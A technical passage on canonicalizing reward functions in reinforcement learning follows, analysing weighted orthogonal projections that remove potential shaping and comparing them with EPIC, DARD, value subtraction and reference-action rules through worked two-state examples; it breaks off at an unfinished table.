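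In the running example, L∞ fails in a different way. The unique member of the class of (0, 1, 0, 0) with the smallest L∞ norm is (−1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3), and for (0, 0, 0, 1) it is (0, 1/3, −1/3, 1/3). A linear rule that chose these two would have to send (0, 1, 0, 1) to their sum, (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3, 2/3), which has norm 2/3. But the class of (0, 1, 0, 1) also contains (−1/2, 1/2, −1/2, 1/2), which has norm 1/2. No minimal canonicalization therefore exists for L∞ in this environment.

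Minimizing the L1 norm doesn't select a unique reward here either. In the class of (0, 1, 0, 0), the smallest sum of absolute values is 1, and the rewards that attain it form a triangle with corners (0, 1, 0, 0), (−1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) and (−2/3, 0, −1/3, 0). The orthogonal representative (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) lies in the interior of this triangle.

The derivative of a squared L2 norm is linear in the reward, so the condition for a minimum is a set of linear equations, and the sum of two solutions is another solution. The L4 norm, which adds up fourth powers, also has a unique minimum in each class, but its equations are linear in the cubes of the rewards, so the sum of two solutions is generally not a solution. The proof for L2 doesn't require a diagonal weighting and works for any norm that comes from an inner product.

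Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances between rewards tracked regret, the return lost by optimizing one reward instead of the other, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. One of their rules searched the shaping class for the smallest reward. They left out its L∞ versions because the optimizer did not converge, though they don't say why. Using L1 to select and scale the rewards and to measure the distance between them gave a correlation of 0.815 with regret, slightly higher than the 0.778 from using L2 throughout. Using L1 to select and scale the rewards but L2 to measure the distance lowered the correlation to 0.576.

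## What happens to the selected reward when the weights change?

Each weighted L2 norm selects exactly one reward from every class, but two weightings can select different ones. With weight 1 on all four transitions, the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) has the representative (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2). Now give the move from x to y a weight of w and leave the other weights at 1. The normal equations then yield

(−4w, 3, −w, 2w) / (7w + 3).

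At w = 4 this is (−16, 3, −4, 8)/31, or about (−0.516, 0.097, −0.129, 0.258). The reward for the heavier transition has shrunk by about two thirds, and the other three entries have moved away from zero. The representative tends to (−4/7, 0, −1/7, 2/7) as w grows without limit, and to (0, 1, 0, 0) as w shrinks towards 0. All these rewards belong to one class, so they rank policies identically.

### How strongly one weight pulls

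Raising the weight of a transition t never moves the representative's value there away from zero. Let A be the representative before the change and B the one after, and let δ be the increase in weight. B minimizes ‖X‖² + δX(t)² over the class, where the length uses the old weights, so

‖B‖² + δB(t)² ≤ ‖A‖² + δA(t)².

But A was the shortest member under the old weights, so ‖A‖² ≤ ‖B‖². The inequality can only hold if B(t)² ≤ A(t)².

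The size of the effect depends on how much a reward on t alone resembles a shaping term. Let h be the share of its squared length that lies in the shaping subspace, which is also 1 minus the diagonal entry of P at t. Multiplying the weight of t by k divides the representative's value there by

1 + (k − 1)h.

Let u be the shaping part of the reward that is 1/w(t) on t and zero elsewhere, so that u(t) = h/w(t). The reward B = A − δB(t)u is in the class and satisfies the balance equations under the new weights. Substituting δ = (k − 1)w(t) and solving for B(t) gives B(t) = A(t)/(1 + (k − 1)h). For the move from x to y, h is 0.7, so multiplying the weight by four divides the value of 0.3 by 3.1, which gives 0.097. The divisor is the same for every reward in the environment.

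Statisticians call h the leverage of a data point. The leverages add up to the dimension of the shaping subspace. In the example, they are 0.3 for each self-loop and 0.7 for each move, for a total of 2. The 10 by 10 grid has 100 squares and up to 500 transitions, so the average leverage is about 0.2. Doubling the weight of a typical transition there shrinks its entry by only about a sixth.

Changing one weight can also flip the sign of other entries. Multiplying the weight of staying in x by 4 turns the representative of (0, 1, 0, 0) into about (−0.211, 0.553, 0.026, 0.263), so the reward for staying in y rises from −0.1 to about 0.026. Whether a canonical reward's entry for a given step is positive or negative therefore depends partly on the weights.

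### Very heavy weights

If we choose as many transitions as there are states, and their rows of G are linearly independent, those rows form an invertible matrix. So for any reward R, exactly one potential produces a shaping term equal to R on all of these transitions. Subtracting that term from R gives C, the only member of R's class that is zero on all of them.

Suppose we multiply the weights of the chosen transitions by a large number k. The length of C doesn't change, since C is zero on those transitions. The representative's length is at most that of C, so k times the weighted sum of its squares on the chosen transitions, using the original weights, is at most ‖C‖². Its values there therefore go to zero as k grows. Since those values determine the potential, the whole representative tends to C.

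Any two transitions in the running example are independent, so shaping can set both of their rewards to zero. As the weights on the two self-loops grow, the reward selected from the class of (0, 1, 0, 0) approaches (0, 1, 0, 0) itself, which is already zero on both. With a weight of 100 on each, the entry for moving from x to y is about 0.95. The limiting rule uses shaping to set both self-loop rewards to zero, so this oblique projection is a limit of orthogonal ones. Every reward in the class of (0, 1, 0, 0) satisfies R(xy) + R(yy) − 2R(xx) = 1, so the rewards on xx, xy and yy cannot all be zero. If the weights on these three transitions grow together, all three rewards stay nonzero.

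These limits also describe the cases in between. Antezana, Corach and colleagues, in *Weighted projections and Riesz frames*, restate a theorem of Ben-Tal and Teboulle about weighted least squares. For rewards it means that every representative is an average of the members C, one for each independent set of the right size. The share of each set is proportional to the product of its weights times the squared determinant of its rows of G. For the reward (0, 1, 0, 0):

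| Transitions with zero reward | Squared determinant × 16 | Member of the class |
|---|---|---|
| xx, xy | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 2) |
| xx, yy | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| xx, yx | 4 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| xy, yy | 4 | (−1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) |
| xy, yx | 9 | (−2/3, 0, −1/3, 0) |
| yy, yx | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

With equal weights, each share is the number in the middle column divided by 20, and the average is (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2). A weight of 4 on xy multiplies the three rows that contain xy by 4, so the total becomes 62 and the entry for xy drops to 6/62, or 0.097 again.

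The theorem limits how far the weights can move the representative. It also bounds how much any positive weighting can stretch a reward, a result that Antezana and colleagues trace to Stewart and O'Leary. In the example, the projections can increase a reward's unweighted length by a factor of up to about 4.35, which they approach as the weights on both transitions out of one state become very large. Large weights on xx and xy, for instance, send (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, −2, −3), which is 3.6 times as long.

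If there is exactly one more transition than there are states, positive weights can select any such average in which each distinct member has a positive share. *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) proves this in terms of data points and features. Suppose a one-way door removes the move from y to x, leaving the transitions xx, xy and yy. The members of the class of (0, 1, 0) that are zero on two transitions are (−1/2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their shares are proportional to 4/w(xx), 1/w(xy) and 1/w(yy), so suitable weights can produce any positive shares. Equal weights select (−1/3, 1/6, 1/6).

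With more transitions, there are some averages that no weighting selects. In the four-transition environment, the class of (0, 1, 0, 1) contains (0, 0, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 0, 0), each of which is zero on two transitions. Their average is (0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5). No weighting selects it, because a selected reward has a weighted average of zero and all four entries here are positive.

### When do two weightings select the same rewards?

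Multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing. Whether anything else is harmless depends on the rows of G. Give each transition from s to s' the vector γe(s') − e(s), where e(s) has a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere. Two weightings w and w' define the same projection exactly when the transitions split into groups such that

1. the ratio w'(t)/w(t) is constant within each group, and
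2. the groups' vectors span independent subspaces, meaning that no nonzero vector in one group's span is a combination of vectors from the other groups.

Let D be the diagonal matrix of the ratios of the new weights to the old. Both projections remove the shaping subspace, so they are equal exactly when they leave the same rewards unchanged. The first leaves X unchanged if WX is orthogonal, in the unweighted sense, to every shaping term, and the second does so if DWX is. The projections are therefore equal exactly when D maps the unweighted orthogonal complement of the shaping subspace into itself. Since D is symmetric, this is equivalent to D mapping the shaping subspace into itself.

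The eigenvectors of D are the rewards that are nonzero only on transitions with one common ratio. Suppose there are two ratios, c₁ and c₂, and split a shaping term F into its parts F₁ and F₂ on the two groups. If D maps shaping terms to shaping terms, then DF = c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ is one, and so is

(DF − c₂F)/(c₁ − c₂) = F₁.

So if we set a shaping term to zero outside one group, the result is still a shaping term. With more ratios, repeating the subtraction removes one group at a time. Conversely, if every such part is a shaping term, then so is DF, because DF is a combination of the parts.

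The value of GΦ on a transition is the ordinary dot product of Φ with the transition's vector. So F₁ is a shaping term exactly when some potential Ψ has the same products as Φ with the vectors of the first group and zero products with all the others. If the spans of these two sets of vectors are independent, we can prescribe the products on each span separately, so such a Ψ exists. If they are not, some nonzero vector u lies in both spans, and we can choose a Φ whose product with u is not zero. The product of Ψ with u would then have to be both zero and nonzero, which is impossible.

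In the running example, two weightings give the same projection only if they are proportional, because all four transitions belong to one group. Their vectors lie in a plane, and no two are parallel. If there were two groups with independent spans, each span would be a line and each group could hold only one transition, which would leave out two of the four.

In other environments, some or all of the weights can change without changing the selected reward. On the ring with a single transition out of each state, all the vectors are independent, so the selected reward is zero under every weighting. In the environment where both actions lead from the first state to the second, the two actions have the same vector. When the second state also has a self-loop, the weight of the self-loop has no effect because its vector points in another direction. The relative weights of the two actions still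 matter. Weights of 3 and 1 turn rewards of 1 and 0.5 into 0.125 and −0.375, while equal weights give 0.25 and −0.25.

More of the weights affect the selected reward when there is discounting. At γ = 1 the vector of a self-loop is zero, so in the two-state example only the ratio between the weights of the two moves matters. Equal weights select (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) from the class of (0, 1, 0, 0), and weights of 4 and 1 select (0, 0.2, 0, 0.8).

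### Zero weights and impossible transitions

If a transition has weight zero, the inner product is degenerate, because a reward that is nonzero only on that transition has length zero. The representative may then not be unique. Antezana and colleagues show that the projection is unique exactly when every nonzero member of the subspace is nonzero on some transition with positive weight.

If staying in y has weight 1 and every other transition has weight zero, the shortest members of the class of (0, 1, 0, 0) are all the rewards (p, 1 + 2p, 0, −p), which have length zero. Replacing the zeros with tiny positive weights makes the shortest member unique, but that member depends on the proportions of those weights. If they are equal, the selected reward approaches (−1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) as they shrink to zero. If the weight of moving from x to y stays four times as large as each of the other two,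 it approaches (−4/9, 1/9, 0, 4/9).

In this example, the representative is unique again when two weights are positive. Putting weight only on the self-loops selects (0, 1, 0, 0), the same result as making the self-loop weights extremely heavy, because only the ratios between weights matter.

Impossible transitions are the natural candidates for zero weight. If the one-way door example keeps the move from y to x with weight zero, the representative of (0, 1, 0, 0) is (−1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The first three numbers are the same as when the move is deleted, and the last is a reward for a move that never happens. Jenner and colleagues delete impossible transitions, which removes this meaningless number. Deletion also resolves the ambiguous cases, because two potentials that fit equally well can differ only in their shaping terms on zero-weight transitions.

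Giving an impossible transition a positive weight is harmful because its reward then affects the representative's values for possible transitions. Suppose the designer never specified a reward for the blocked move and the code contains a placeholder of −10. Under equal weights, the representative of (0, 1, 0, −10) is (0.6, −1.7, 3.9, −2.8). With a placeholder of 0, it is (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2). The two rewards agree on every transition the agent can make, but their representatives are quite different.

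In larger environments, most of the weight can fall on impossible transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, count at least 10,000 conceivable transitions in a 10 by 10 grid if some action could connect every pair of squares. An agent that moves one square at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400. Weighting all conceivable transitions equally would put more than 96 per cent of the weight on impossible ones, whose rewards may be unknown or undefined.

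With continuous states, sets of zero weight are unavoidable, because a single transition usually has zero weight. In this case, Jenner and colleagues keep every triple of state, action and next state, and use only the weights to mark the impossible ones. Two rewards count as the same if they differ only on a set of total weight zero.

### What should the weights stand for?

Equal weights on the possible transitions are the obvious default because they require no policy or data. Jenner and colleagues grant that they are arguably somewhat canonical when everything is finite. Even then, they depend on how the designer lists the actions. If two buttons both move the agent from x to y for the same reward, equal weights count the move twice. The second button gives the agent no new options, but it changes the representative of (0, 1, 0, 0) to about (−0.471, 0.176, −0.118, 0.235), with the same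 value for both buttons.

The problem is worse for continuous states, because they can't be listed and counted. Suppose a state is a distance r between 0 and 1. A uniform weighting over r puts half the weight on distances below 1/2. The same states can be described by r², and a uniform weighting over r² puts only a quarter of the weight there. Each weighting is uniform in its own variable, but the two generally select different rewards.

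Using a reference distribution makes the choice of weights explicit. EPIC and DARD already average over such distributions, which must give positive probability to every action and every state, or for DARD every reachable state. Fixing the distribution in advance treats all rewards in a comparison the same way and lets other people repeat the calculation. The same distribution should also be used to choose the representative and to measure the distance. Skalse and colleagues point out that EPIC's original definition allows the two to differ, which breaks some of its theoretical results.

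The objection to judging a learned reward on a test set applies here too. Good agreement on one distribution of transitions does not guarantee good agreement on another, and optimizing the reward changes which transitions the agent encounters. For example, a reference distribution built from demonstrations gives little weight to the strange behaviour that an optimizer might discover.

One could instead weight each transition by a policy's occupancy measure, the discounted expected number of times the policy uses it. The equal weights in the two-state example are already of this kind, because they are proportional to the visits of an agent that starts in a random state and flips a coin at every step. With occupancy weights, the weighted total of any reward is the policy's expected return. The weighted total of a representative is zero, so a policy's expected return is always zero under the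 representative selected with its own weights.

If an agent starts in x, moves out of x with probability 0.9 and stays in y with probability 0.9, the weights on xx, xy, yy and yx are 0.11, 0.99, 0.81 and 0.09. With these weights, the projection turns the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) into about (−0.495, 0.047, −0.037, 0.422). Only the rare transitions, xx and yx, get rewards far from zero. These rewards are informative, since the agent would do better to leave y more often and collect the original reward of 1 for xy again. But the agent's experience provides the least data about these transitions.

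A deterministic policy gives zero weight to every action it doesn't choose. The representative may still be unique, but the weights don't account for the size of the rewards for those actions. Mixing in some random behaviour keeps all the weights positive, but the amount of randomness must then be chosen. The weights also change whenever the policy does.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm re-estimates the canonical reward from the current policy's own trajectories at every round of training. Instead of using weighted squares, they measure a reward in the same way as they measure the adversary's changes to it, by adding up along the trajectories the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over actions. They reason that a representative chosen by another measure could admit rewards outside the budget they set for the adversary.

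In a test on a simulated two-legged walker trained with perturbed rewards, the return was −259.6 without canonicalization. The matched rule raised it to −188.1 and a plain L2 projection raised it to −199.0, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about ±9 for both over five random seeds. The plain projection achieved about 85 per cent of the matched rule's improvement, and the two intervals overlap. A random potential gave −226.2, with an interval of ±37. On these figures, removing the shaping part matters much more than how the remainder is measured.

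Weighting by expected deployment emphasizes errors where the agent will actually go, but the agent's path depends on the reward, so finding the weights requires solving the decision problem first. Under (0, 1, 0, 0), the best policy alternates between the two states and so uses only the two moves. Putting weight on those moves alone selects (−2/3, 0, −1/3, 0), in which both moves earn zero and staying in either state earns a negative reward.

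If every reward gets the weights of its own best policy, the rule also stops being linear. The best policy under (0, 0, 1, 0) moves to y and stays there, which gives the representative (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2). Adding the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) gives (0, 1, 1, 0), which has the same best policy as (0, 0, 1, 0) and the representative (−1, 0, 0, −1). But the representatives of the two separate rewards add up to (−7/6, 0, −1/3, −3/2). A deployment weighting defines a projection only if it uses the same forecast of the agent's behaviour for every reward.

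## Which known canonicalizations are projections, and are they orthogonal?

Only some of the linear rules that choose one reward from each class are orthogonal projections. Most rules in use are instead derived from value functions, averages over imagined transitions, or a convention in econometrics. All linear rules that return a reward in the same class as their input share one algebraic form.

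### The general form

Suppose C is a linear rule that sends every reward to a member of its own class and sends all members of a class to the same reward. Assume also that γ is below 1 and every state has an exit, so that different potentials have different shaping terms. Since C(R) lies in the class of R, the difference R − C(R) is the shaping term of exactly one potential. That potential depends linearly on R, so we can write it as BR, where the matrix B has one row per state and one column per transition. Therefore

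C = I − GB.

A shaping term GΦ belongs to the class of the zero reward, so C must send it to zero, which gives GΦ = GBGΦ. G sends only the zero potential to zero, so BGΦ = Φ for every Φ, or

BG = I.

B must recover the potential of any pure shaping term, and every B that does so gives a rule that satisfies the assumptions.

Multiplying out gives BC = B − BGB = 0, so every output X of C satisfies BX = 0, which is one linear equation per state. C leaves unchanged any reward that already satisfies these equations. C is therefore a projection, and C(R) is the only member of the class of R that satisfies the equations.

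One can also start from the equations, written as MX = 0, where M has as many rows as there are states. They define a canonicalization if zero is the only shaping term that solves them. MG is then invertible, and B = (MG)⁻¹M. Setting M = GᵀW gives the orthogonal projection, and the equations are then the balance conditions.

Most of these rules are not orthogonal under any weighting. BG = I still holds if we add to any row of B a row that vanishes on all shaping terms, and the space of such rows has dimension the number of transitions minus the number of states. In the two-state example, a rule therefore has four free numbers, while a weighting has three, ignoring its overall scale. The 10 by 10 grid has 460 transitions if the agent can't step off the edge, so a linear canonicalization has 36,000 free numbers and a weighting has 459.

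The argument applies only to linear rules. Subtracting the value function of each reward's own optimal policy also picks one member of every class, but this rule is not linear, as the deployment weighting showed, so no matrix B represents it.

### Value subtraction

If the policy stays fixed instead, the rule becomes linear. Let V be the policy's value function under R. Value subtraction returns

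R(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s).

Skalse and colleagues prove linearity by writing V(s) as the dot product of R with the policy's occupancy measure starting from s. The rows of B are the negatives of these occupancy measures. By the earlier telescoping sum, the return of GΦ from s is −Φ(s), so BG = I. Value subtraction is therefore a projection for any fixed policy.

Under the chosen policy, the expected reward of one step from s plus γ times the expected value of the next state equals V(s), by the definition of V. The output's expected one-step reward is this sum minus V(s), so it is zero in every state.

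Take the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) and the policy that stays or moves with equal probability. Its values satisfy

V(x) = 1/2 + V(x)/4 + V(y)/4 and V(y) = V(x)/4 + V(y)/4,

so V = (0.75, 0.25), and the representative is

(−0.375, 0.375, −0.125, 0.125).

The two rewards out of x average to zero, as do the two out of y. The orthogonal projection with equal weights gives (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2), a different member of the same class.

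Skalse and colleagues mostly use a version that also replaces each reward by its average over the next state. That version removes S'-redistribution along with shaping, so it projects away a larger subspace. They also remark that V can be calculated in an environment designed to make the calculation easy, rather than the one in which the agent will act. This works for both versions because shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s) under any transition probabilities.

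### EPIC and its imagined process

EPIC does not look like value subtraction at first. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, choose a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Let ρ(s) be the average reward for leaving s when the action and the next state are independent draws from these distributions, and let r be the average of ρ over the state distribution. The canonical reward is

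R(s,a,s') + γρ(s') − ρ(s) − γr.

Informally, subtracting ρ(s) removes the potential of s, adding γρ(s') removes that of s', and the last term removes a constant.

The formula is exactly value subtraction in an imagined process. In this process the agent picks its action from the action distribution, and the next state comes from the state distribution, regardless of the current state and the action. The expected reward of one step from s is then ρ(s). Since the next state doesn't depend on s, the value of s is ρ(s) plus a constant:

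V(s) = ρ(s) + γr/(1 − γ).

Substituting this into value subtraction gives the EPIC formula, because the constants contribute (γ − 1)·γr/(1 − γ) = −γr. EPIC is therefore a projection for γ below 1, and its outputs are the rewards that average zero from every state when actions and next states are drawn independently. At γ = 1, the constant subtracted by the last term is no longer a shaping term, so the output can fall outside the original reward's class.

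In the two-state example, the next state determines the action, so we can write a reward as a function of the current and next states. If x and y are equally likely, EPIC's imagined process is the same as the policy that stays or moves at random, so EPIC also sends (0, 1, 0, 0) to (−0.375, 0.375, −0.125, 0.125). This agreement doesn't extend to the grid, where the imagined process jumps between distant squares, which no policy can do.

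Gleave and colleagues include these jumps on purpose. The state and action distributions do not depend on the environment's transition probabilities, and a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment. An evaluator who does not know the deployment environment therefore has a reason to consider every combination of states.

The formula also requires the current state S and the next state S' to have the same distribution. Estimates from finite episodes can violate this, because starting states and final states differ. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that a potential Φ then leaves behind the term γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')]. This term is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect the correlation that EPIC uses to compare rewards, but the output is no longer a single reward per class. This can be fixed by averaging ρ in the last term over the distribution of next states,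 since those are the states in which the imagined process continues. The leftover term is then zero even when the two distributions differ.

### No weighting makes EPIC orthogonal

For γ strictly between 0 and 1 and at least two states, EPIC is not the orthogonal projection for any positive weighting of transitions. Let D(a,s') be the product of the probabilities that EPIC gives to action a and next state s', all of which are positive. Suppose some positive weighting w makes EPIC orthogonal. For a state s, let Q be the reward that equals D(a,s')/w(s,a,s') on every transition out of s and zero elsewhere. EPIC's equation for s then becomes ⟨X, Q⟩ = 0 for every output X. Since the projection is orthogonal under w, only shaping terms are orthogonal to all outputs, so Q = GΦ for some potential Φ.

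For any other state u, Q is zero on the self-loop at u, so (γ − 1)Φ(u) = 0 and therefore Φ(u) = 0. Q is also zero on the transition from u to s, so γΦ(s) = Φ(u) = 0, and Φ(s) = 0 because γ is positive. The potential is therefore zero everywhere, and so is Q. This is a contradiction, because Q is positive on the transitions out of s.

At γ = 0, a shaping term only subtracts the same constant from every reward out of a given state, so EPIC is orthogonal if the weights out of each state are proportional to D. This is also true at any γ below 1 if there is only one state.

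The proof uses only the self-loops at the other states and a transition from one of them to s. The two-state example has these, so value subtraction is not orthogonal there either, whatever policy we fix. An orthogonal projection can still agree with value subtraction on a single reward. With weights of 1, 1, 3 and 3 on xx, xy, yy and yx, the orthogonal projection selects (−0.375, 0.375, −0.125, 0.125) from the class of (0, 1, 0, 0), as value subtraction does under the random policy. But value subtraction sends (0, 0, 1, 0) to (−0.125, 0.125, 0.625, −0.625). Under these weights, that reward's total out of x is 0 and its total into x is −2, so the balance fails and the orthogonal projection selects a different reward.

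Without such self-loops, value subtraction can be orthogonal. Suppose state x has two actions that both lead to y, and y has two that both lead back to x. The balance conditions require the weighted total reward out of each state to be γ times the weighted total out of the other. Since γ < 1, both totals must be zero. Value subtraction imposes the same condition if its policy chooses actions in proportion to their weights.

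Dropping the requirement that the inner product be a weighting of transitions makes every linear canonicalization orthogonal. Given any such C, define a new inner product of R and Q as

⟨CR, CQ⟩ + ⟨R − CR, Q − CQ⟩.

If a canonicalization C is a linear projection that sends shaping terms to zero, it is orthogonal under the inner product ⟨CR, CS⟩ + ⟨R − CR, S − CS⟩, where ⟨·,·⟩ weights all transitions equally. Only the zero reward has length zero under this product, because R is the sum of CR and R − CR. The outputs of C are orthogonal to shaping terms because R − CR is zero for an output and CR is zero for a shaping term. For value subtraction under the random policy in the example, this product gives the unit rewards on xx and xy an inner product of 1/8, whereas any weighting of transitions would give zero. Calling a canonicalization orthogonal is therefore informative only if we first restrict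 the inner product, for example to weightings that represent how often each transition occurs or how much it matters.

### A reference action with zero reward

Econometricians face the same ambiguity when they infer people's preferences from repeated choices. They commonly fix the reward of one reference action at zero in every state. Magnac and Thesmar analysed the field's identification problem in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied identifiability for inverse reinforcement learning in 2021.

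The convention canonicalizes a reward function by value subtraction for the policy that always takes the reference action. If that action's outcome is random, its expected reward becomes zero. In the example, with staying as the reference action, the convention is the oblique projection described earlier, which sets both self-loop rewards to zero and turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, −2, 0, 1). This projection is a limit of orthogonal projections but is not one itself.

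Setting the reward for staying in x to zero requires changing the other rewards too. Changing only that reward would turn (1, 0, 0, 0) into the zero reward, which is in another class. Under the convention, the −2 for leaving x and the 1 for returning to it preserve the information that staying in x was rewarded. The convention is therefore a harmless normalization only if the analyst estimates the remaining rewards without further restrictions.

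The result also depends on the reference action. If moving is the reference action, (0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (−2/3, 0, −1/3, 0), but if staying is the reference, it doesn't change.

### Why DARD is not a projection

EPIC's jumps cause trouble when the reward comes from a trained model. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data resembles this transition, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrarily wrong, and EPIC mixes it into the canonical rewards of ordinary transitions. DARD draws next states from a model of the environment instead. Let σ(s) be the average reward of one step from s when the action is random and the model supplies the next state. The output is

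R(s,a,s') + γσ(s') − σ(s) − γE[R(S',A,S'')].

Here S' is a random successor of s, S'' a random successor of s', and A a random action. Shaping cancels out of this formula, so all rewards in a class have the same output. The proof uses no property of the transition model, so this holds even if the model is badly wrong.

Skalse and colleagues object that the last term, which pairs a successor of s with a successor of s', depends on s and s' jointly. A shaping term is a function of s' plus a function of s, so the output can leave the class.

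In the two-state example with equally likely actions, the successors of x and y have the same distribution, so DARD coincides with EPIC and the problem doesn't show. Now let the action distribution choose staying with probability 3/4. DARD then sends (0, 1, 0, 0) to

(−7, 15, −3, 3)/32.

The coordinates a and b identify a reward's class. They are 1 and 0 for the original reward and 0.8125 and 0.0625 for DARD's output, so the output belongs to another class. Applying DARD again gives 0.664 and 0.102. Both coordinates tend to zero with further applications, so DARD gradually erases the reward.

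A reward and its DARD output do not always order policies the same way, a question Skalse and colleagues call unclear. For the reward (0, 1, 0, −0.05), b is −0.05, and an agent in y does better by staying there than by moving to x and settling. For the DARD output, b is about +0.02, which reverses the order of these two plans.

The mismatch in the last term is there for a reason. Suppose S'' were a successor of S' instead, so that every transition in the formula could really happen. Writing T for the average over one random step, a potential Φ would then leave behind

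γ²[(TΦ)(s') − (T²Φ)(s)],

and the output would depend on the shaping. Looking further ahead pushes the leftover to higher powers of γ, and continuing forever gives value subtraction. DARD instead stops after two steps and makes the leftover cancel by pairing states that may not be connected.

Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs are not fully realistic, but they argue that the pairs are much closer to possible transitions than EPIC's, and that learned rewards were relatively insensitive to the errors in their tests. The one-way door allows a comparison. The move from y to x is impossible, the agent in x stays or moves with equal probability, and the code contains a placeholder of −10 for the blocked move. Changing the placeholder from 0 to −10 changes the outputs on the possible transitions as follows:

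| Rule | Change on xx | Change on xy | Change on yy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, with x and y equally likely | +1.25 | −1.25 | +3.75 |
| DARD | +1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Value subtraction, random policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DARD changes fewer reward values than EPIC, as intended. EPIC's three changes form a shaping term, so its output still ranks the possible policies correctly, but DARD's output can misrank them because its single change is not a shaping term. For example, DARD turns the reward (0, 1, 0) on the possible transitions into (0.875, 0.25, 0). Staying in x forever then returns 1.75 and leaving returns 0.25, whereas leaving is better by 1 under the original reward.

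Skalse and colleagues also criticize DARD using a ring of three states and two rewards that are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones. They show that DARD puts a positive distance between the two rewards, but they compare the outputs on all combinations of states. Wulfe and colleagues compare outputs on a coverage distribution of transitions, which they collect by running policies in the environment. Both outputs are zero on the ring's possible transitions, so the example is evidence against the choice of comparison set more than against the formula. The one-way door example is a stronger criticism because its error appears on a transition the agent can make.

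DARD only correlates its outputs and never trains an agent on them, so a moderate departure from the class may do little damage. Its model also predicts one step at a time, which avoids the errors that build up over long simulated trajectories. But a canonicalization can use the dynamics without leaving the class. Value subtraction under a policy in the real environment is a projection and uses no impossible transitions, though it needs an accurate value function, which is harder to get than an average over two steps.

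### What obliqueness costs

An orthogonal projection never makes the difference between two rewards longer. An oblique one can, and the geometry determines by how much. Let X = C(R), and let P be the orthogonal projection for the chosen weights. R and X are in the same class, so their orthogonal representative is the same, PX, and R is at least as long as PX. If θ is the angle between X and the shaping subspace, the length of PX is sin θ times the length of X. Hence

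‖C(R)‖ ≤ ‖R‖/sin θ,

where θ is now the smallest angle between the image of C and the shaping subspace. Equality holds if R is the orthogonal representative PX for the X with the smallest angle. Since C is linear, the same factor applies to the difference between two rewards. An orthogonal projection has an angle of 90 degrees and a factor of 1.

With equal weights in the two-state example, value subtraction under the random policy has an angle of about 63 degrees and a factor of 1.12. EPIC with equal state probabilities is the same map in this example, so it has the same angle and factor. The reference-action rule has an angle of 45 degrees and a factor of 1.41 when the reference action is moving, and about 18 degrees and 3.16 when it is staying. The reward (−3, 1, 3, −1) is its own orthogonal representative and has length 4.5. Value subtraction under the random policy turns it into (−2.5,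 2.5, 2.5, −2.5), with length 5. The rule with staying as the reference turns it into (0, 10, 0, −10), with length 14.1.

The factor can grow without limit as γ approaches 1. With staying as the reference action and γ = 0.99, the reward (1, 0, −1, 0) becomes (0, −199, 0, 199), because an agent that always stays in x earns 1 at every step, and the rule subtracts the whole discounted sum from the reward for leaving. Under the random policy the same reward becomes (0.995, −0.995, −0.995, 0.995), because the starting state soon stops affecting where the agent is, so the values of x and y stay close together.

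In EPIC's imagined process, the state after one step doesn't depend on the starting state, which keeps the magnification small. Each output is one reward plus averages of rewards with coefficients γ, −1 and −γ, so its absolute value is at most 2 + 2γ times that of the largest reward. Gleave and colleagues also show that changing the reward for a single transition (s, a, s′) by λ changes the shaping that EPIC applies by at most λ(1 + γP(s))P(a)P(s′), where P(s), P(a) and P(s′) are the probabilities of the starting state, action and next state under EPIC's state and action distributions. They conclude that the state and action distributions should be broad, so that no single error has much influence.

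A large factor does not change the ranking of policies, because the output stays in the same class. It matters when reward values are compared or estimated, because an error of ε in a learned reward can become an error of ε/sin θ in its representative. The factor also depends on the weights used to measure length, and it equals 1 under an inner product that makes the given rule orthogonal.

| Method | Condition on its output, for every state | Orthogonal under some positive weighting? | Needs the dynamics? |
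|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-free reward | Weighted total out equals γ times weighted total in | Yes, by construction | Only the list of possible transitions |
| Value subtraction | Expected one-step reward under the fixed policy is zero | Not in the two-state example, but possible in special environments | Yes, or samples from the environment |
| Reference action | Expected reward of the reference action is zero | Not in the two-state example, where it is a limit of orthogonal projections | Yes, for the reference action |
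| EPIC | Average reward over independent actions and next states is zero | No, for γ between 0 and 1 and at least two states | No, but it needs rewards for impossible transitions |
| DARD | None that fixes a member of the class, so it is not a projection in general | Does not apply | Yes, a one-step model |

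## When do different projections rank policies the same way?

The orthogonal projection, EPIC and value subtraction generally turn the same reward into different reward values. Two rules still rank all policies the same way if both are projections that remove exactly the shaping subspace and γ is below 1. The difference in expected return between any two policies is then the same under both rules.

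### The agreement theorem

Let C and D be two projections that remove exactly the shaping subspace. Applying C twice does the same as applying it once, so C sends R − C(R) to zero. The only rewards that C sends to zero are shaping terms, so R − C(R) is a shaping term. By the same argument R − D(R) is one too. Subtracting the two gives

C(R) − D(R) = GΦ

for some potential Φ. By the telescoping sum, every policy's expected return under C(R) is its expected return under D(R) minus E[Φ(s₀)]. This constant doesn't depend on the policy, so it cancels when we subtract one policy's return from another's.

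The reward (0, 1, 0, 0) in the two-state example has four different representatives under rules from earlier sections. For an agent that starts in x, they give these returns:

| Rule | Representative | Stay in x | Move, then stay in y | Move at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
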